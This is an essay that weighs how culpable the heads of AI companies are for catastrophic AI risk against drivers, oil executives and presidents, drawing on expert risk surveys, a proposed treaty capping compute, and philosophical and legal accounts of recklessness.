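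AI employees have also written an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They face a smaller version of the same trap, because an engineer who refuses dangerous work alone may lose her job to someone else. If hundreds refuse together, their employer can't easily replace them, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when most of the company's staff threatened to quit. Signing a letter is a much smaller step than refusing to work, but it shows each employee how many others might join a refusal.

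The companies can fairly point to obstacles to slowing down. Competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to do so, and an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. According to Scher and colleagues, even an agreement between the United States and China would probably gain only a couple of years before some third country caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that provides for worldwide enforcement. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and would require approval for runs above a hundredth of that limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or equivalent computing power outside a monitored site.

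Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist and that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. The treaty would need governments, because companies can't inspect one another's data centres across borders or impose sanctions. Governments that could negotiate a halt and choose not to therefore share authorship of the risk, and they too are led by a small number of people.

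How far being trapped excuses a company depends on what it does to get out. If it publicly states the terms on which it would stop, supports laws that would bind it and admits independent inspectors, it has a reasonable excuse for not stopping alone. If it lobbies against those laws while blaming its rivals, it is helping to maintain the trap, as is an oil company that obstructs climate policy. A driver who votes for a carbon tax has done much of what she can to escape her own trap.

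## Where the positions part: what makes an author of risk culpable

### One author or a billion

Being trapped or replaceable may excuse people, but neither has much to do with how many of them create a danger. An invented example can isolate the effect of numbers. Suppose a developer releases an AI model that has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths.

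Now suppose instead that a billion motorists each add one part in a hundred billion to the chance of a climate disaster that would kill everyone. Together they also create a 1% chance. Each motorist causes

8,000,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.08

expected deaths, and the billion of them cause 80 million.

If everyone in the example has the same knowledge and the same reasons, the developer does as much wrong as all the motorists together. So the example supports the claim if "more clearly culpable" means that each AI decision-maker bears more blame than each emitter, but not if it means that the total wrong is greater. If it means that we can be surer who is to blame, the claim gains some support in practice, because it is far easier to find out what one developer decided than what a billion motorists did.

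The motorists' shares are less trivial than they look. With eight billion people at risk, one part in a hundred billion amounts to about 0.08 expected deaths, roughly the same as pointing a twelve-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at a stranger and pulling the trigger.

People who think tiny contributions carry no blame will instead conclude that the developer does something terrible and the motorists do nothing wrong, so the total wrong is greater when one person creates the danger. But then the developer could remove most of the wrong by sharing out the work. He could send each of a billion customers a button that adds one part in a hundred billion to the risk, and offer a small discount for pressing it. We would certainly blame him for sending the buttons, but if the customers knew what the buttons did, it is harder to believe that they did nothing wrong.

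Those who think complicity can't be divided reach yet another result. Parfit thought each of his torturers was as bad as someone who tortures a victim alone. If the motorists are like them, each could be as much to blame as the developer, and having fewer authors wouldn't increase the blame on each. This is plausible for people who act together on purpose, such as the developer's staff, but much less so for a billion motorists who are strangers to each other.

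Courts sometimes divide fault into percentages. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), a study of how people blame those who make a decision and those who carry it out, cites an American judge who assigned BP 67% of the fault for an oil spill. Such percentages have to add up to 100 because they determine how much each party pays, but blame has no fixed total.

### Foresight

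The developer and the motorists in the example have the same knowledge and reasons, but real people differ in both. The table compares four of them, each facing a typical decision.

| | Ordinary driver | Oil executive | President with launch authority | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Going for a Sunday drive | Opening a new oil field | Ordering a nuclear strike | Releasing a more capable model |
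| Foresight | Knows that fuel warms the planet, but not how much harm one drive does | Employs specialists who can estimate the harm | Knows what the weapons do, but perhaps not whether a reported attack is real | Knows that a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is |
| Cost of refraining | An afternoon's pleasure | Profit, perhaps a job | Little in peacetime; under attack, perhaps the chance to retaliate | Profit, the company's lead, perhaps a job |
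| Effect of refusing | World fuel use falls by perhaps 40% of what she saves | World oil use falls by perhaps 60% of the field's output | No strike | Unknown; perhaps a short delay |
| Benefit to the people at risk | None | Cheaper fuel, but little for the poorest | Perhaps protection, for citizens and allies | Possibly large for everyone |

Defenders of the Sunday drive excuse the driver because she can't foresee harm to anyone in particular. The head of an AI company can't either, so that standard would excuse him too. People who think small contributions carry real blame require only a general awareness of danger, which all four have.

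Anyone who wants to blame the AI company and acquit the driver needs a standard that separates the two, such as how much each could easily have found out. A driver would have to read academic papers to learn that about 310,000 drives like hers cause one death, while an oil executive can ask his staff about the harm. A president knows what a warhead does to a city, but in the few minutes after a warning he has no time to find out more.

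The head of an AI company can't say that nobody warned him of the danger when his own safety researchers publish estimates of it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Coxon also claimed executives choose measured words for the press but admit their fear in private. Nobody can check his account of those private remarks, but Hubinger's estimate is public.

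Sincere optimists are harder to judge. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called fears of an AI takeover overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). If blame depended only on what people believe, a developer who shared his view would be innocent, while a more worried developer who released the same model would be guilty. This would reward people for not thinking about the danger. It is better to ask whether the optimists' belief was reasonable, which would require them to explain why they were so confident despite so much disagreement among their colleagues.

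### The cost of refraining

The driver would lose only an afternoon's pleasure by not driving, but the harm she would do by driving is also small. Suppose preventing one death is worth $10 million, which is somewhat less than American regulators assume. At one death for every 310,000 drives, each drive does about $32 of harm on average. If the drive is worth $50 to her, the benefit exceeds the harm, though the people she endangers get none of the benefit.

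An oil field that produces 100,000 barrels a day causes about 3,000 expected deaths a year on Bressler's estimate, or 1,800 if rivals would have replaced 40% of the oil. Those 1,800 deaths amount to $18 billion of harm. An AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone does $80 billion of expected harm. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. An executive's salary and share options are negligible beside these sums, so any good defence of the head of an AI company must rest on what he does for other people or on what his rivals would do without him.

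Disagreements about emitters are mostly about how much they would have to give up to emit less. Those who excuse emitters have in mind people who would lose a job or go cold, while those who blame them have in mind cuts that are easy to make. Those who think climate change has few authors can add that an executive who gives up a new oil field loses only profit, whereas his customers may have no way to get to work without fuel.

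People inside AI companies can usually find other work, so staying is a choice. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Nanda's reason for staying is good if his work does reduce the risk, but it doesn't apply to a colleague whose work only makes the models more capable.

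### Whether refusing would help

AI developers and oil companies both plead that rivals would replace them, and a driver could add that the petrol she saves makes fuel slightly cheaper for everyone else. With the same illustrative responses to price that let rivals replace 40% of a barrel left in the ground, world consumption falls by

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%

of the fuel she saves. An oil company that withholds the same amount achieves 60%. On these figures about 775,000 cancelled drives would prevent one death, instead of 310,000. Her refusal still makes a difference on average, and so does the oil company's.

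A president can't use this excuse, because no rival will order an American strike if he doesn't. Even when enemy missiles are on the way, his own launch would kill people who would otherwise have lived.

Nobody knows what effect it would have if the head of an AI company refused to continue. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that one expert thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the cold war. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says that the companies could stop unilaterally and that they exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem. Both could be right, since it may be easy for one company to stop but very hard to get everyone to stop. If Irving is right, the companies have a choice, but it doesn't follow that one company's refusal would make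 the world much safer.

If "it would have happened anyway" excuses a driver, it also excuses an AI developer when it is equally true. People who think complicity matters regardless of the difference one makes will reject the excuse in both cases. But it is usually a weaker excuse for the developer, because even if most of an extinction risk would exist without them, the small part they add can mean millions of expected deaths.

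### Benefits to the people at risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks others may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The Sunday driver's emissions don't meet this condition, because the people they endanger get nothing from her outing. If deterrence works, a nuclear arsenal meets it for the citizens it protects, but not for people in neutral countries.

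AI developers have a better claim than either of these, because new medicines could eventually reach almost everyone. But nobody has arranged for that. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, fears that productivity gains will stay with organisations that can afford the most advanced models. Even if the benefits reached everyone, people could still object that they had no say in how fast to take the risk.

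Surveys suggest that many people want the benefits to come more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey from the same month in which most of the national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks, supported that survey. AI researchers are more evenly split. When AI Impacts, a research group, asked them in December 2024 what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

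### Harm that has happened and harm that may never happen

A serious objection to ranking AI above climate change is that climate change is already killing people. Scientists have linked hundreds of heatwaves to emissions and estimated how much individual companies contributed. No AI catastrophe has killed anyone, and the estimates of its probability come from opinion surveys. A critic can therefore make an AI executive look guiltier by choosing a higher estimate, which she can't do with measured temperatures.

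Some specialists think the warnings aren't yet scientific claims. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares designing a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins it. Their criticism applies most strongly to exact percentages. Humanity's survival until 2036 would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction, because that estimate implies a 90% chance of survival.

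The ethical part of the objection is that AI companies have perhaps wronged nobody if the catastrophe never happens. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek disagrees because he thinks that risk interferes with people's autonomy, a view he developed in *Imposing Risk* (2017). According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, he tests this view on pure cases, in which the danger never leads to an injury and any distress the victim feels doesn't count. Suppose someone hides a trap on one of several paths across a field. A walker who happens to take another path arrives unhurt, but she had fewer safe paths to choose from, and a risk of extinction would leave her none.

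*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* argues that three recent attempts to show that a risk can be a harm all fail. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man and the gun doesn't fire, it is strange to say that the man wakes up worse off. But a risk can wrong people without harming them. A stranger who walks through your house while you are out violates your rights even if he leaves everything as he found it. Hansson's right against risk can work in the same way.

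Barbara Fried argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that requiring harm doesn't separate good risks from bad ones, because nearly everything people do might hurt somebody. A developer must decide on a release before anyone knows how it will turn out, so a rule based on the outcome can't guide that decision.

Smith uses revolver cases to show that even a minute risk can be outrageous, and suggests thinking about risk in terms of what is normal as well as what is probable. If making toast killed a neighbour, we would look for a special explanation, such as a faulty wire, but a death in Russian roulette would need none. This test might let us judge AI risks without agreeing on their probability. Few people would look for a special explanation if a company lost control of a system that nobody fully understands. But the steps from there to everyone's death would need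 a great deal of explaining, so the test counts more clearly against risking serious accidents than against risking extinction.

Results may still affect blame. Thomas Nagel described a driver who hasn't had his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop, he will blame himself terribly, but if no child appears, he has only been a little careless. Philosophers call this moral luck, and many think it can't change how much blame he deserves. Finkelstein (2003) sets out their argument in *Is risk a harm?*. People are responsible only for what they control, and two drivers who take the same unjustified risk control the same things, even if only one kills somebody.

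If luck does affect blame, AI companies benefit from it more than oil companies. A developer who takes a 1% risk of killing everyone will most likely kill nobody, in which case people would probably forgive him. An oil executive can hardly be lucky in that way, because his product does harm through so many storms, floods and hot days that the good and bad luck mostly cancel out. So anyone who thinks results matter has a reason to judge the oil executive more severely in most of the futures we survive. But no developer can cite his future luck as a reason for taking the risk.

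The objection most weakens the claim that we can be surer about AI. We know who is taking the risk with AI but disagree about how large it is, whereas the disagreement about climate change is over who is responsible for harm that we know people are suffering.

### What the experts estimate

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of opinion about AI catastrophe. For the latest survey, it wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. It collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of the group's previous survey.

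The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and published the latest estimates in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports the forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site. In 2026, two news organisations ran smaller polls. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers (reported by Alliancy), and Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts (reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

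| Survey | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | Chance by 2030 that each of 24 AI risks has a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | More than 10% for 18 of the 24 |
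| Metaculus | March 2026 | Chance that humanity is extinct, or almost extinct, by 2100 from any cause | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Chance by 2100 that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century | At least 10%, according to more than four in ten |
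| Svenska Dagbladet | November 2026 | Chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, by 2050 | From very low to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |

People often misquote these figures. Aaron Scher, a researcher who helped draft a treaty for a worldwide halt, told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which many people might survive.

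Experts also disagree enormously, which the medians don't show. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates ranging from effectively zero, from LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

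Differences in wording may explain little of this, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the 2023 question got similar answers. Wording mattered much more in the group's questions about timing. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect them to be able to take over every occupation until 2098. Since the median answers to such similar questions differed by 56 years, the researchers may not hold very firm views about extinction either.

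Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, three times the average among researchers in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. They may therefore underestimate the danger, but people who already worry about it are also more likely to study those ideas.

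Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, and also that nobody knows how to estimate it. This uncertainty is not a reason to treat the risk as zero. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a rational decision-maker should allow for the possibility that the experts are wrong. Suppose you are 90% sure that the danger is zero, as LeCun believes, and otherwise accept 10%. Your own estimate should then be

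0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1%.

To put the risk at one in a million, you would have to be 99.999% sure that the optimists are right. Someone could dismiss a baseless prophecy with that much confidence, but it is hard to do the same with an estimate that half of a large group of researchers share or exceed.

On a rough comparison, these surveys don't establish that AI's total expected harm is greater than climate change's. By Bressler's central figure, a year of the world's carbon dioxide emissions causes about nine million deaths, which is also the expected toll of a one-in-900 chance of human extinction. If the AI Impacts median of 10% were entirely a risk of extinction, spread evenly over the years to 2100, the annual chance would be slightly higher, at about one in 740. But the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% is for a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, which makes a minimum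 of just over a million expected deaths a year, or a fifth of that if progress is slow.

They still leave little doubt that the expected harm per author is greater for AI than for emissions. Suppose AI's expected toll were 90,000 deaths a year, a hundredth of the toll from emissions, and a thousand people made all the important decisions. Each would account for 90 expected deaths a year, about 80,000 times as many as the average emitter.

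### The recklessness test

Criminal law has long had to decide when someone deserves punishment for taking a risk. The *Model Penal Code*, a text that many American states have drawn on, says that a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding it must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Some offences need no victim. In New Jersey it can be a crime to recklessly create a risk of serious injury to five or more people, as a model jury instruction from New Jersey Courts explains. Applied to morality rather than law, the definition gives four questions:

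1. Did the person know about the risk?
2. Was it substantial?
3. Would a reasonable person have thought it unjustified?
4. Was taking it far below the standard of ordinary decent conduct?

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that whether a person knew of a risk depends on what was in their own mind, while whether they were justified in taking it depends on what a reasonable person would do. Even a very large risk can be justified. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* cites an example from the Code's chief drafter, in which a surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient when the patient has no safer option.

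The Sunday driver knows about the risk in general terms and has only a slight justification for taking it. But she isn't reckless, because one death in hundreds of thousands of drives isn't a substantial risk for a single trip, and millions of decent people drive for pleasure. Asking whether her conduct is ordinary clears her rather too easily, since that test can hardly condemn anything nearly everyone does. A lifetime of wasteful driving and flying comes closer to recklessness.

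The oil executive knows about the risk, which is substantial, and in one respect he is worse than reckless. Under the Code, a person causes a result knowingly if he is practically certain that it will follow, and anyone who sells millions of barrels can be practically certain that somebody will die. A car maker can be equally certain that some of its cars will kill people, but we don't call it a murderer, because most of us think cars are worth having. The executive's culpability therefore depends on whether his conduct is justified. Supplying fuel to people who have no alternative probably is, but opening a new field while lobbying against the policies that would make it unnecessary probably isn't.

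A president who orders an unprovoked nuclear strike is more than reckless, because he means to destroy the targets and knows that people will die. Recklessness is a much better description of a president who launches on an unconfirmed warning. He knows that the alarm may be false and that the risk is extreme, so whether he is reckless depends on whether he could safely have waited. Keeping the weapons ready also means consciously taking a substantial risk, and whether that is reckless depends on whether deterrence justifies it.

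The head of an AI company could hardly deny knowing about the risk, unless he had always been an optimist. Whether the risk is substantial depends on its estimated probability. A 1% chance of killing everyone is obviously substantial, and even a one-in-a-million chance is hard to dismiss when the loss would be so great. Ordinary conduct offers little guidance, since so few people have ever been in his position, but other dangerous industries provide a comparison. Aircraft designers have to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, and no AI developer can show anything of the kind.

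Developers might still justify the risk by the many lives AI could save. But one reader of Hanania observes that a system clever enough to cure every disease would probably also be capable of killing us. If so, developers can't count the full benefits while assuming that the system will be too weak to be dangerous. The surgeon's defence also fits them badly, because humanity, unlike his patient, is not dying and has not agreed to the risk, and it might get most of the benefits a few years later at a much lower risk. Waiting would do real harm to people who are already terminally ill, but most of those at risk are not.

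By this test, a chief executive who believes the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and who could wait without making the world more dangerous, is reckless. One who has good grounds for thinking the chance is below one in a million probably isn't. Many of the people who run AI companies say their position is different, because they accept that the danger is large but think a rival would handle it worse. They resemble a surgeon who operates because a less skilled colleague is about to. That could justify a great deal, but nobody has a record of building superhuman AI safely, whereas a surgeon can point to his own record and his colleague's.
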